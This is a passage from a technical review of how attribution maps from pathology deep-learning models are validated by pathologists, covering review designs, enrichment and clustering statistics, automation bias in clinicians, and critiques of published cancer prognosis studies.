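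**Scoring one tile at a time** is practical to compute because it needs only one run of the small network per tile. It ignores context, so a tile gets the same value on every slide. Hense and colleagues describe a head and neck tumour that a model had classified as negative for human papillomavirus, with a predicted probability of infection close to 0. When the tiles were scored alone, every one got between 0.95 and 0.97. The map was useless because the model had never learned how to handle a slide with only one tile.

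Another approach is to build a model that needs no separate explanation. *Additive MIL* describes models that add up tile scores to get the slide's score, so each region's contribution can be computed exactly. A pure sum has trouble with combinations such as tumour next to fat. Hense and colleagues tested this with sets of handwritten digits, where the label depended on whether a set contained two consecutive numbers. The additive model had an AUROC of 0.77 (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one), against 0.88 for an ordinary attention model.

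### What researchers have used in practice

For several years, researchers used these methods side by side with little concern for the difference. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Pan-Cancer Integrative Histology-Genomic Analysis via Interpretable Multimodal Deep Learning*, combined slides with genetic data from 5,720 patients with 14 types of cancer. They used Integrated Gradients for the genes and attention for the tissue. Their charts show how much each gene raised or lowered the patient's risk, but for each slide they show only where the attention was high.

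To learn which cell types went with higher or lower risk scores, they had to compare patients. They took the quarter with the highest predicted risk and the quarter with the lowest, and counted the cells of each type in the most attended 1% of each slide. A difference between the groups suggests which cell types go with a high score, but it can't show that a particular tile raised a particular patient's score.

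The study also estimated the share of attribution that went to tissue rather than genes, which averaged 8.9% in clear cell kidney cancer. In the same cancer, Krishnamoorthy and Pal (2026) found that slides received a median of 77% of the attribution, with CT scans receiving the rest. Each figure is a share within one model and depends on that model's other inputs, so the two don't conflict. Neither measures how much of a patient's prognosis is visible in the tissue.

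More recent work applies Integrated Gradients, LRP and similar methods to the tissue as well, partly because they have mostly done better than attention in tests of whether maps are faithful. Innani and colleagues advise researchers to state the baseline and number of steps whenever they use Integrated Gradients. They recommend publishing at least one gradient-based map with one made by changing the input, and describing where they disagree. For the two-tile slide, researchers would report that LRP gives the muscle 0 and occlusion gives it −1.6. A pathologist who sees the muscle in blue on one map and colourless on the other would then know that the model hasn't changed.

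## How do pathologists check a map, and what would count as agreement?

To check a map, a pathologist looks at the highlighted tissue and names what is there. How researchers organise this review matters as much as the attribution method. Most areas of a tumour contain something that pathologists link to outcome, so a pathologist who looks for a familiar feature will usually find one.

### Four kinds of review

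The simplest check is free commentary, in which researchers show a pathologist a few maps and ask what the bright regions contain. The review *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* explains that if a map for a high-risk prediction highlights poorly differentiated tumour cells, the tissue fits the prediction, but if it highlights folds, empty background or scanner artefacts, the model may have learned a shortcut. Commentary is good at catching such faults. In Krishnamoorthy and Pal's kidney study, a single map revealed the pen ink.

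It is poor evidence of agreement, though. The same article lists necrotic debris as a warning sign, but necrosis is a known prognostic feature in colorectal and kidney cancer. Unless someone sets a rule beforehand, a necrotic tile can count as either a fault or a success.

In structured labelling, researchers take the top-scoring tiles from each slide and pathologists give each tile a label from a fixed set. In *A deep learning framework for efficient pathology image analysis* (2025), one pathologist checked 25 tiles on each of 50 randomly selected colorectal cancer slides and recorded how often they showed artefacts such as pen marks instead of tumour. In *Seeing Beyond the Lesion* (2026), a study of brain and spinal cord tissue, a neuropathologist examined the five highest-ranked tiles from each of 183 slides for each of four encoders, and recorded only whether red blood cells from the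 sampling procedure filled more than half of the tile. Because there was only one reader, the researchers treated the percentages as descriptive and used them only to compare encoders.

Labelling shows how common a feature is in the tissue the map ranks highest. It works badly for features that need a wider view. Pathologists count tumour buds in a field of 0.785 square millimetres, about 60 times the area of the tiles Kather and colleagues used. Labelling only the top tiles also leaves out tissue that lowered the score.

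Another design measures how much a map overlaps with the relevant regions, which a pathologist outlines before seeing the map. Software calculates the intersection over union (IoU), the area that the map and outline share divided by the total area they cover. An IoU of 1 is a perfect match. *Browser-Based Multi-Cancer Classification Framework Using Depthwise Separable Convolutions for Precision Diagnostics* reports a mean IoU of 0.08 between Grad-CAM maps and expert outlines, but still interprets this as a sign that the maps align with clinically informative zones. Two regions that each cover 15% of an image would have an average IoU of about 0.08 if placed at random, so the reported value means little without a chance level for comparison.

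The definition of a match also matters. *Small-lesion evidence under budgeted whole-slide acquisition* (2026) compares ways of choosing which parts of a lymph node slide to examine. On slides with only isolated tumour cells, random tiles captured 59.9% of the tumour deposits and a selection method called SASHA captured 49.5% when any overlap counted. When the researchers required substantial overlap, SASHA captured more than random tiles, 46.3% against 42.7%. Choosing the tiles with the most attention beat SASHA under either rule, so that result is more trustworthy.

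Overlap suits features with a clear outline, such as a necrotic area. But a model may need only part of a feature to recognise it, and a faithful map would then have a low IoU. Overlap scores also can't reveal features that nobody outlined.

The last design replaces the reader with software that counts cells or measures tissue in the highlighted areas. Chen and colleagues used it to count cells in the most attended 1% of each slide. *Quantification-based explainable artificial intelligence for deep learning decisions* applies a related idea, explaining a liver cancer classifier with measured features of tissue shape and structure. Software can cover thousands of tiles without being biased by expectations about the result, but it finds only what its developers trained it to find, and its errors may differ between highlighted and ordinary tissue.

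Counting can also take a lot of preparation. To build a set of tumour-budding tiles for *Towards Cellular-Scale Interpretability in Pathology Foundation Models for Biomarker Assessment*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a bud detector on slides with an antibody stain that makes tumour cells easier to see. They then transferred the detected locations to matching H&E slides and filtered the candidates with a second model. Pathologists still had to check the final labels.

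### Compared with what?

A pathologist might find necrosis in 60 of the 200 top-scoring tiles from a set of colon cancer slides. Whether that is a lot depends on how much necrosis the slides contain. To find out, researchers can have the pathologist label 200 random tiles from the same slides in the same way. Enrichment is the share of top-scoring tiles with the feature divided by the share of random tiles with it.

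| Random tiles with necrosis | Enrichment | 95% interval if all tiles were independent | 95% interval with ten similar tiles per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 200 | 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.7 | 0.6 to 2.5 |
| 10 of 200 | 6 | 3.2 to 11 | 1.3 to 27 |

In the first row, necrosis is nearly as common in ordinary tissue as in highlighted tissue, so there is little sign that the map preferentially highlights it. In the second row, the same 60 tiles are strong evidence that it does. The last column accounts for similarity between tiles from one patient, as explained under "Ten tiles from one patient" below.

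Enrichment also depends on where the comparison tiles come from. A section of bowel contains muscle, fat and normal lining as well as tumour, and tumour necrosis can occur only in the tumour. Suppose that all the top tiles in the second row come from tumour, but only 100 of the 200 random tiles do. The ten necrotic tiles are then 10% of the random tumour tiles, and the enrichment within tumour is 3 instead of 6. The original figure was twice as high because the top tiles were more likely than random tiles to come from tumour. For a risk score, random tumour tiles are usually the better comparison, since every patient in the study has a tumour.

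Even when enrichment is high, the model may be responding to something that tends to occur beside necrosis, such as crowded nuclei, rather than to necrosis itself. Only experiments on the model can distinguish these possibilities.

### What the readers know, and how many there are

A pathologist who knows that a tile comes from a high-risk patient may look harder for signs of a poor prognosis. Blinding prevents this by hiding the risk score and the patient's outcome. In a tile review, it should also hide the map's colours, and the highlighted and comparison tiles should be mixed in random order.

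Many reviews blind their readers only partly. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, three specialists in blood disease rated 150 Grad-CAM maps of blood cells without knowing the true cell type. But they could see the model's predicted class and its confidence, so a high rating for the map may partly reflect agreement with the prediction. Liu and colleagues had eight pathologists rank three kinds of map for 25 cases without knowing which method had made which map. The new method, CytoMap, came first in 86% of rankings by senior pathologists and 97% by junior ones. This is good evidence that pathologists preferred CytoMap, but they might prefer it because it marks small groups of cells instead of broad areas, even if it reflected the model less well than the older methods.

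The researchers also need to settle the feature list before anyone sees the tiles, with definitions and an option for "none of these". If they test 20 unrelated features at the usual 5% level and none is enriched, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. Choosing the features after looking at the tiles is worse because nobody knows how many possibilities the readers considered. Open comments can still help spot a new feature, which researchers can then define and test on other patients.

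It takes several readers to tell whether the labels are reliable. In *PathoGaze1.0* (2025), ten readers diagnosed the same 60 lymph node slides and reached a Fleiss' kappa, which extends the usual kappa to more than two readers, of 0.54. The average kappa between pairs of readers was 0.77 for normal slides and slides with large metastases, but 0.38 for normal slides and slides with very small metastases. Reviewers of attribution maps are therefore likely to agree much better on a large necrotic area than on a single invaded vessel.

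Agreement also drops when the images are unfamiliar. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), four pathologists reached a kappa of 0.75 on real colorectal tissue but only 0.31 on artificial images generated to show what the model had learned about each tissue type.

A blinded reader's labelling errors make a real enrichment look smaller. Suppose necrosis is present in 30% of highlighted tiles and 5% of comparison tiles, an enrichment of 6. A blinded reader who recognises 80% of necrotic tiles and wrongly reports necrosis in 5% of the others would find it in 27.5% and 8.75% of tiles, an enrichment of only 3.1. Without blinding, errors can raise or lower the enrichment. Kappa cannot be calculated if no two readers label the same image, as in the blood cell study, where each specialist rated a different set of 50.

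### Cases the model got wrong

A review of only successful predictions can't show whether sensible maps go with correct answers. Liu and colleagues asked pathologists to examine errors in predicting HER2, a protein that guides breast cancer treatment. In 46% of the errors the map mixed tumour with background, in 39% it marked distracting tissue that wasn't cancer, and in 15% it marked the right tissue. The pathologists rated the maps as fairly useful for both correct and incorrect predictions, so their ratings didn't reliably indicate whether the model was right.

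*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) covers chest X-rays, where errors are easier to define. The maps changed between hospitals but didn't identify the model's mistakes. The link between how plausible a map looked and whether the prediction was correct varied by hospital, and for one type of network it reversed.

Errors are harder to define for risk scores. If a group of patients has a 40% chance of dying within five years, most of them will survive, which doesn't mean the score was wrong. Researchers can still include patients with high scores who lived long and patients with low scores who died early. If necrosis is equally common in the highlighted tiles of high-scoring patients who died and those who survived, it may explain the scores, but it doesn't help distinguish the two groups.

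### Ten tiles from one patient

Tiles from one patient share the same tumour, staining and often the same small area of tissue, so the second tile adds less information than the first. If 60 of 200 tiles are necrotic, with ten tiles sampled from each of 20 patients, they could be three tiles from every patient or all ten tiles from six patients. In the second case, the finding depends on six tumours, and one more or one fewer necrotic tumour would change the count by ten tiles.

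Statisticians estimate how much information is lost to correlation between tiles with a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tiles per patient and ρ is the correlation between tiles from the same patient. With ten tiles per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 200 tiles carry about as much information as 36 independent ones. The last column of the enrichment table uses this figure. For an observed enrichment of 6, the range compatible with the data still lies above 1, but it now runs from a slight enrichment for necrosis to a very large one.

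The simplest remedy is to calculate one value per patient, such as the share of highlighted tiles with necrosis minus the share of comparison tiles with it, and then analyse those values. Labelling more tiles from the same patients helps much less than adding patients. *Seeing Beyond the Lesion* compared encoders using one percentage per slide, but some patients contributed several slides, so these values weren't fully independent.

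### Testing tissue that the model picked

Another problem arises when researchers use the same data to choose a region and to test it. Suppose tile measurements are pure noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and researchers examine only tiles above 2. One of them measures 2.5. Noise exceeds 2.5 only 0.6% of the time, so a test that ignores how the tile was chosen gives a p-value of 0.006. But every tile they examined was already above 2, and 27% of such tiles exceed 2.5 by chance, so the correct p-value is 0.27.

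The same thing can happen with whole patients. A survival model learns which tissue precedes early death in its training patients. If researchers then test whether the highlighted tissue predicts death in those same patients, part of the association exists because the model was trained to find it. The usual solution is to choose the feature in one group of patients and test it in another. Having a pathologist label tiles blind isn't enough, because the model learned from the outcomes which tiles to highlight.

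Selective inference corrects the p-value directly by calculating it only among data that would have led to the same selection, as in the example with the cut-off of 2. *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (Hashimoto, Nishino and colleagues, September 2026) adapted it to attention models. The method takes a tile whose raw attention number is above a threshold and finds the most similar tiles from separate slides of normal tissue. It picks the most central of these as a reference and measures the distance between the two tiles. The p-value is the probability of a distance at least that large if the tiles differed only by noise, given that the method chose the same tile and reference.

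With a moderate threshold, the test that ignored the selection was too cautious, because the reference was chosen for its similarity to the tile. Its false positive rate rose well above 5% when the researchers accepted only tiles above the 99.99th percentile of attention in normal data. Reviews of attribution maps can be nearly this strict, since choosing the top ten tiles from a slide with 24,000 means taking those above the 99.96th percentile.

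On lymph node slides with large metastases, the corrected test found a significant difference from normal tissue in 57% of 1,962 high-attention tiles. On normal slides, it did so in 3.7% of 297 tiles, close to the intended 5%. With the standard Bonferroni correction for multiple testing, the rates were only 11.7% and 0%. The 1,962 tiles came from just nine slides, so the 57% is less certain than the number of tiles suggests. In one example, a region had high attention but didn't differ significantly from its normal reference.

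The method can't yet replace a pathologist's review of a risk score. It tests whether a tile differs from normal tissue, which almost any tumour tile does, so a survival study would need references from low-risk tumours instead. It also assumes simple random noise of known size and has only been worked out for a basic attention model. Applying it to Integrated Gradients would require a new description of how the tiles were selected.

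### How maps and AI advice sway their readers

Evans, Retzlaff and colleagues (2022), in *The Explainability Paradox*, were the first to combine quantitative and qualitative methods to study how users respond to AI explanations in digital pathology. According to Ecosyste.ms' *xai-in-digital-pathology*, a listing of the survey's code, participants rated seven example explanations of a result for Ki-67, a protein that marks dividing cells. Drawing on this work, Plass, Kargl and colleagues (2023), a group that includes Evans, warn in their review *Explainability and causability in digital pathology* that ambiguous explanations can encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to accept whatever fits an existing belief. They add that few pathologists know which technique made a given map or what its limits are, and they recommend interactive displays that let users ask how the prediction would change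 if the tissue were different.

Other reviews raise the same concern. *Decoding pathology* notes that maps are especially hard to judge when the predicted property has no typical appearance. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes an "illusion of interpretability" when maps match clinical intuition.

Experiments with pathologists have mostly tested numerical advice, not maps. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. Experts were more likely to follow the AI's estimate when it was close to their own mistaken one. Time pressure made them rely more on the AI overall but weakened this effect.

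A further analysis, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), found that AI help improved the experts' estimates on average, but in about 7% of cases they dropped a correct estimate for a wrong AI one. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

This kind of experiment would work for maps too. Pathologists would label plain tiles, then label them again after seeing the colours. If labels such as "necrosis" became more common only in the highlighted tiles, some of the agreement meant to support the map would be caused by seeing it.

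Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged AI explanations, mostly heatmaps. Of the 33 studies that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. But explanations added little accuracy in one of the better studies, where 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans correctly 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% when a heatmap was added. The gain from the heatmap wasn't statistically significant, and 31% of the changes prompted by the explanations were wrong. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations help keep clinicians from following incorrect AI advice. Two found that they helped, and both had replaced the ordinary heatmap with designs that made clinicians weigh alternatives.

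The evidence has clear weaknesses. Din and colleagues rated 60% of the studies at high risk of bias, the median study had ten clinicians, and few studies used tissue slides. The findings also mainly concern diagnosis, where a clinician can often check the answer. A survival prediction may take years to check, so a pathologist has less chance to learn that a convincing map was misleading.

### The August 2026 recommendations

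The review by Innani and colleagues, written for a computational pathology group within the medical imaging society MICCAI, recommends that a map have both causal validity and causability before doctors trust it. Causal validity is close to faithfulness, while causability is close to plausibility but also requires that the explanation help an expert understand the result. Researchers assess causability by expert agreement and by comparison with established criteria such as the Gleason grades.

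For location maps, they recommend checking against regions drawn by experts and testing whether the maps stay consistent across scanners and hospitals. For named features such as stroma, they recommend comparing what the model treats as the feature with what pathologists mark, because the two can diverge. They found that only a few studies combined tests of the model, checks of named features and comparisons between hospitals. They also note that the field has no shared set of slides with reference explanations and that regulators haven't specified how much evidence is enough. They suggest that a simple picture may be enough for low-risk uses such as sorting slides before review, but that high-risk uses should require several methods and testing at more than one site.

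Experts disagree about how necessary explanations are. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts, convened by the European oncology society ESMO, that recommended explanations for AI-based tests but did not consider them mandatory. On that view, strong trial results can justify using a test that nobody can fully explain. Innani and colleagues themselves hold that explanations matter most for new tools and high-stakes decisions.

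Causability also has a drawback for research on new features. A faithful map that marked tumour clusters near fat before pathologists had described them would have scored badly.

To test a known feature such as necrosis at several sites, researchers would repeat the blinded tile review on patients from a second hospital with a different scanner. They would decide beforehand what enrichment counts as agreement, for instance an interval calculated by patient that stays above 1.5. The enrichment of 6 from 20 patients would not meet that standard, because its interval starts at 1.3.

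## What have pathologists found in the highlighted regions?

Pathologists who examine highlighted tissue mostly find features they already know. In patients a model rates as high-risk, they usually report poorly differentiated tumour cells and dense, fibrous stroma. In patients it rates as low-risk, they report well-formed glands. The studies disagree about necrosis, immune cells and fat. Most of them compare the highlighted tiles of high-risk patients with those of low-risk patients, not with random tiles from the same slides. That comparison describes the highlighted tissue but doesn't show whether these features are more common there than elsewhere on the slide.

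### Six hundred tiles from a lymph node model

The most detailed count is in *DeepLNM* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a model that predicts whether colorectal cancer has reached the lymph nodes, not how long the patient will survive. The model receives a slide of the primary tumour, a CT scan and text from the admission notes, but no images of the nodes. Its AUROCs at two outside hospitals were 0.872 and 0.848. Most of the information seems to come from the slide, since the AUROC was 0.895 with the slide alone, 0.835 with the scan alone, 0.691 with the text alone and 0.928 with all three.

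Node status is part of stage, so tissue that predicts node status should overlap with tissue that predicts survival. But some patients without node spread die of their cancer and many with node spread survive, so a survival model could rely on different tissue.

One study used Integrated Gradients to score the tiles. It randomly selected 60 correctly predicted patients, 30 with node spread and 30 without. Two senior pathologists then reviewed each patient's ten highest-scoring tiles. The most common feature in patients with spread was poorly differentiated glands, found in 43.3% of tiles (130 of 300). In patients without spread, it was lymphocytic infiltration, found in 26.3% (79 of 300). The mix of features differed significantly between the groups. Both results fit what pathologists know about grade and lymphocytes.

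All 600 tiles came from the top of the ranking, so the review had no lower-ranked tiles from the same slides for comparison. Poorly differentiated glands may be more common throughout tumours that have spread, in which case tumour tiles chosen at random would show much the same difference.

The percentages are also less precise than they would be with 300 independent tiles per group. If the correlation between tiles from the same patient is 0.5, the 95% interval around 43.3% runs from about 30% to 57%.

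The choice of slides also affects the result. Two senior pathologists selected one slide per patient for the deepest invasion and enough tumour, and they excluded slides with extensive necrosis, so the review can't show how the model treats heavily necrotic tumours. Necrosis still appeared among the 50 highest-scoring tiles from patients whose cancer was predicted to have spread, along with poorly differentiated cells and a desmoplastic reaction (new fibrous tissue growing around a tumour).

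All 60 patients had correct predictions, although the model was wrong for about one patient in eight in internal validation (87.1% accuracy). Zhang and colleagues show maps for false positives and false negatives in their supplement, but the percentages cover only correct predictions.

The article also doesn't make clear which method produced the maps. The Results section names Integrated Gradients, but the figure caption and the Methods section describe attention scores between 0 and 1. The Methods section calls red areas "positive evidence" and blue areas "negative evidence", but a low attention weight isn't evidence against anything. As the article describes it, the model's last attention step gives one weight to the whole slide, one to the scan and one to the text, so it couldn't supply a score for every tile.

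Even if the scores did come from Integrated Gradients, their direction depends on which output the researchers explained. If they explained the probability of spread, the top tiles from a patient without spread are those that raised that probability most. If they explained the predicted class, the top tiles are those that contributed most to a prediction of "no spread". Only the second case fits the researchers' interpretation that lymphocytes go with a favourable prediction. The main article doesn't specify the output or the baseline.

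Zhang and colleagues also grouped tiles by their embeddings. They describe cluster 1 as necrotic nuclear debris in the figure caption but as poorly differentiated tumour cells in the main text. Cluster 4 is normal neuromuscular tissue in the caption but mostly connective tissue in the text. Each cluster may contain both, but the labels depend on which tiles someone looks at.

Every tile in cluster 1 came from a patient whose cancer had spread, which is odd because necrosis and poorly differentiated cells also occur in patients whose cancer has not. This may be because the embeddings came to contain information about the patient's label during training. The clusters would then partly reflect the prediction instead of the tissue's appearance.

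### Survival models in colorectal cancer

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied survival directly in *An Explainable Multimodal Deep‐Learning Model Using Histopathological Image and Clinical Information*, using slides from 3,381 patients in China, Australia and the United States, together with age, sex and stage. The C-index for death from colorectal cancer was 0.811 in the Australian cohort and 0.730 in the American one.

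The maps show attention weights. In the typical cases shown, the brightest areas matched the tumour epithelium, the layer of cancer cells that forms glands. Pathologists examined the five tiles with the highest attention on each high-risk slide and confirmed invasive growth, abundant stroma and poorly differentiated tumour clusters. The article doesn't report how many tiles or pathologists were involved or mention blinding, so these findings are expert commentary and don't measure how often the features appeared.

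The researchers also used HoVer-Net, software that outlines and classifies cell nuclei, to count cells in the high-attention tiles of the Australian cohort. Tiles from high-risk patients had a larger share of stromal cells and smaller shares of lymphocytes and necrotic cells. These are shares of all cells, so a rise in one type lowers the others. For example, if a tile of 100 cells has 20 lymphocytes and 5 necrotic cells, adding 100 stromal cells would cut the lymphocyte share from 20% to 10% and the necrotic share from 5% to 2.5%, without changing the number of either. The smaller lymphocyte and necrotic shares may therefore partly reflect abundant stroma.

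Stage also complicates the comparison, because the model receives it as an input and the high-risk group had more advanced tumours. In the Australian cohort, the hazard ratio for high against low risk fell from 8.93 to 3.60 after adjustment for age, sex and stage. Tissue differences between the risk groups may therefore just be differences between early and late tumours. Comparing tiles from patients at the same stage would be more informative.

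Jiang and colleagues also collected evidence that doesn't rely on visual judgement. They measured gene activity in tumour tissue from 111 patients, taken right next to the tissue on the slides. Genes linked to antibodies and T-cell activation were more active in the low-risk group, and genes linked to blood vessel growth were more active in the high-risk group. Estimated numbers of B cells and myeloid dendritic cells were higher in the low-risk group, but these differences were barely significant (p = 0.045 and 0.048), and the researchers tested several cell types.

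In two public samples, gene activity had been mapped across the slide, so it could be matched to individual tiles. In the low-risk sample, the high-attention tiles contained many T cells and plasma cells. In the high-risk sample, they contained endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, and neutrophils, a type of white blood cell common in acute inflammation. Gene activity identifies cell types more reliably than looking at stained tissue, but one patient per risk group is too few to show a general pattern.

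*Post-hoc Interpretation of Deep Learning-based Survival Model on Colorectal Cancer* (Le, 2026), a master's thesis from the University of Turku, gives the most open account of a survival model's errors. It examines a model that predicts whether a patient will die of colorectal cancer within five years. The data came from 1,381 patients who had surgery in Helsinki between 1982 and 2009. The model had an AUROC of 0.79 and a C-index of 0.738.

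Le selected slides on which the model was at least 80% confident and took the 50 tiles with the highest attention from each. On slides where the model predicted death, these tiles lay mainly where the tumour was invading, including the outer surface of the bowel and the surrounding fat. They showed enlarged, irregular nuclei, tumour cells growing in sheets or small clusters, and immature desmoplastic stroma, which is loose and jelly-like and lacks the orderly fibres of mature stroma. In most of these slides, stroma appeared to fill more than half of the tile area. On slides where the model predicted survival, the tiles lay more often in the tumour epithelium and the bowel's muscle layer, and showed preserved glands and milder nuclei.

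Le then grouped the tiles into 75 clusters and used regression to find the ten that best accounted for the predicted probability of death. Reviewers looked at up to 15 typical tiles from each, drawn from different patients. Several clusters showed stroma-rich tumour, but a few contained only pale tissue or bundles of collagen, with no clear link to any known feature. Some clusters differed mainly in colour, even though the slides had been colour-corrected.

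The thesis connects the small tumour clusters to tumour budding, but the tiles are too small to test that. Each is about 61 micrometres wide, and the standard field for counting buds has about 200 times the area. Reviewers must often have seen only part of a gland when judging its structure.

Le also reviewed the model's errors. Among patients the model wrongly predicted to die, the top tiles again showed abundant stroma and small tumour clusters, though in the example shown the stroma was less aggressive than in patients who did die. Among patients it wrongly predicted to survive, the top tiles had less stroma and many neutrophils. The features Le found in the correct predictions therefore also appear in the wrong ones, so they are better evidence of how the model makes its predictions than of whether patients survive.

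Some errors came from the slides. The model sometimes gave high attention to blank spaces inside the tissue. A few patients had only a slide of a lymph node or of the tumour's edge. In one patient, the software had split the slide into three pieces, with predicted death probabilities of about 0.46, 0.42 and 0.71. The average was just above the 0.5 threshold, so the model predicted death, but the patient survived. A map of the third piece alone would have shown the reasons for its high score, but the other two pieces scored below the threshold.

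Some of the old slides have holes where earlier researchers had punched small round samples out of the tissue blocks, choosing the areas that pathologists considered most important. In one slide in the thesis, most of the holes lay within the high-attention area. The pathologists chose those areas before the model existed, so the map can't have influenced them, but the match may only mean that both the pathologists and the model favour tumour over normal bowel.

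Other colorectal studies that Le reviews report similar features. In a 2024 study by Wei and colleagues, pathologists examining Grad-CAM maps found immature stroma, disorganised glands and small poorly differentiated clusters in the high-risk regions, and inflammatory cells in the low-risk ones. Another 2024 study included 4,428 patients but showed maps for only six selected high-risk cases, in which the highlighted tissue was poorly differentiated tumour and fat invaded by tumour. Zhou and colleagues (2023) linked high risk to crowded cells and nuclei of varying size, but also found crowded cells in patients wrongly rated as high-risk.

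These studies agree quite well on differentiation and stroma, but they aren't fully independent. The models of Zhang et al., Jiang et al. and Le et al. all use versions of the same encoder, UNI2. If UNI2 represents stroma and gland structure especially well, all three models could easily use those features. Zhang et al. and Jiang et al. both used the American TCGA slides as well. Similar findings from a model with a different encoder, trained on other patients, would be stronger support than a fourth study of the same kind.

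### Pancreatic cancer

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pathomics Signature for Prognosis and CA19‐9 Interception in Pancreatic Ductal Adenocarcinoma*, trained a network to separate patients whose cancer returned within 12 months from those who remained recurrence-free for more than 36 months. They gave each tile its patient's label. Patients between these limits had neither label, so the network learned from the extremes.

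Chen and colleagues mapped the important regions with an adapted form of Grad-CAM. They interpreted red as a sign of poor prognosis and blue as a sign of good prognosis. Pathologists who reviewed the maps found desmoplastic stroma, necrosis and a high nuclear-to-cytoplasmic ratio (nuclei that take up an unusually large part of the cell) in the deep red regions, and immune cells in the deep blue ones.

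Grad-CAM can't establish that interpretation, because blue usually marks tissue that contributed little to the prediction. Immune cells could be blue because they lowered the predicted risk or because the model hardly used them. The paper also contradicts itself, since the results section links immune cell infiltration to good prognosis while the discussion section lists it among four features associated with poor prognosis.

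To support the map, the researchers tested whether the four features predicted outcome on their own. In the training cohort, the C-index was 0.646 for immune cells, 0.602 for dense stroma, 0.581 for necrosis, 0.558 for the nuclear ratio and 0.708 for all four combined. Pathologists could have measured this link between tissue and outcome without a model, and it doesn't establish that the model used the features.

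The researchers also found the features in maps from a model trained on these patients and then tested them on the same patients, which probably inflated the results. Their full signature, which combines many features from the network, had a C-index of 0.752 for recurrence-free survival in the training cohort and 0.673 in patients from two other hospitals. The C-indices of the individual features might drop by a similar amount, which would leave the nuclear ratio barely better than chance.

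Chen and colleagues also report that more than 60% of patients with each of the three unfavourable features had a bad outcome, but this could be close to the average for this disease. In the external cohort, the classifier's reported sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value imply that about 76% of patients had a bad outcome. Patients in the training cohort did better, so their overall rate of bad outcomes was probably lower.

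### Models trained on gene tests

Two further studies trained models to predict the result of a gene test instead of the patient's outcome. Their maps show which tissue is associated with the test result, so they give less direct evidence about survival.

In *Translational deep learning models for risk stratification*, Nguyen, Do-Huu and colleagues (2025) used slides from 292 patients with gastric cancer. In an earlier study, the same group had given each patient a risk score based on the activity of genes linked to low oxygen and immune status. High-risk patients had shorter survival and responded less well to immunotherapy. The new model was designed to sort patients into high and low risk from their slides.

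The best version had an AUROC of 0.70 in a test set of 19 high-risk and 25 low-risk patients. The 95% interval is roughly 0.54 to 0.86, so the model may be only slightly better than chance. A version limited to tumour tiles had an AUROC of 0.53. The researchers concluded that the tissue around the tumour carries useful information, but the two versions also differed in design.

Attention was highest in areas with dense lymphocytes at the tumour's edge and in the stroma. In the caption of the example map, the researchers interpret red in these areas as the model's highest confidence in predicting high risk. Pathologists labelled tiles as tumour or normal for an earlier step, but the article doesn't describe any pathologist reviewing the maps.

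Attention doesn't show whether a tile raised or lowered the predicted risk, although the caption implies that it does. Lymphocytes were bound to be informative because immune status is part of the gene score. Removing the lymphocyte tiles and recalculating the prediction would help show the direction of their effect.

*Deep Learning on Histopathological Images to Predict Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk* (Shamai, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to predict the score from Oncotype DX, a 21-gene test that doctors use to decide whether patients with hormone receptor-positive, HER2-negative breast cancer need chemotherapy. The study used 8,284 patients from TAILORx, a randomised trial built around that test, for training and testing. In 2,407 held-out patients, the model identified high gene scores with an AUROC of 0.898. Its scores also separated patients by recurrence about as well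 as the gene test did.

To map the scores, the researchers treated each block of 10 by 10 tiles as a small slide and ran the model on it, which gave the model more context than scoring one tile at a time. In a separate gradient-based map, invasive tumour had the most influence on the model, tumour still confined to the ducts had less, and stroma, benign tissue and injected gel had very little.

High-scoring cases had higher grade, more dividing cells and more inflammation around the tumour than low-scoring cases, which had little inflammation. Some low-grade tumours also scored high, and some high-grade ones scored low. The researchers suggest that the model detects subtler features beyond grade, but some of these mismatches could be errors. The findings come from visual inspection, without counts, and the article doesn't report how many readers took part.

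A separate analysis, which doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of an attribution map, supports the link with grade. When the researchers predicted the gene score from clinical variables alone, grade contributed the most. When they added the slide, grade contributed almost nothing further, which suggests that the image already contained most of the predictive information in grade.

Block scores closely matched the whole-slide score, even for small areas of tumour. Shamai and colleagues conclude that the signal lies in individual tumour cells or small clusters rather than in the large-scale structure of the tissue. This is plausible, but the model also uses the patient's age, tumour size and hormone receptor status. If the researchers gave it the same values for every block, these would make the scores similar regardless of the tissue. Scoring the blocks from the image alone would be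 a cleaner test.

### Evidence from other organs

In 2019, Courtiol and colleagues studied mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs and other organs, using a survival model called MesoNet. The regions that most influenced the model lay mainly in the stroma and showed inflammation, cells of varied appearance and vacuoles (small empty spaces in cells). Pathologists usually classify mesotheliomas by the shape of the tumour cells and had relied less on the stroma for prognosis.

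The review *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* describes a similar case. Pathologists examined representative image features from a model that predicts biochemical recurrence, a rise in a blood marker after treatment. They found that non-cancerous stroma was prognostic, although pathologists don't normally assess it in prostate cancer. Stroma therefore seems to matter in several organs, but the breast model shows that this isn't universal.

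The liver cancer study *Leveraging deep learning for prognostic stratification of hepatocellular carcinoma using histopathological images* has a better review procedure than most. Two pathologists, who knew neither the patients' outcomes nor the model's predictions, independently compared high-attention areas with tumour cellularity, necrosis and stromal infiltration. They settled disagreements by discussion. But the review was qualitative, so it produced no frequencies, and the paper gives no kappa for the pathologists' agreement before discussion.

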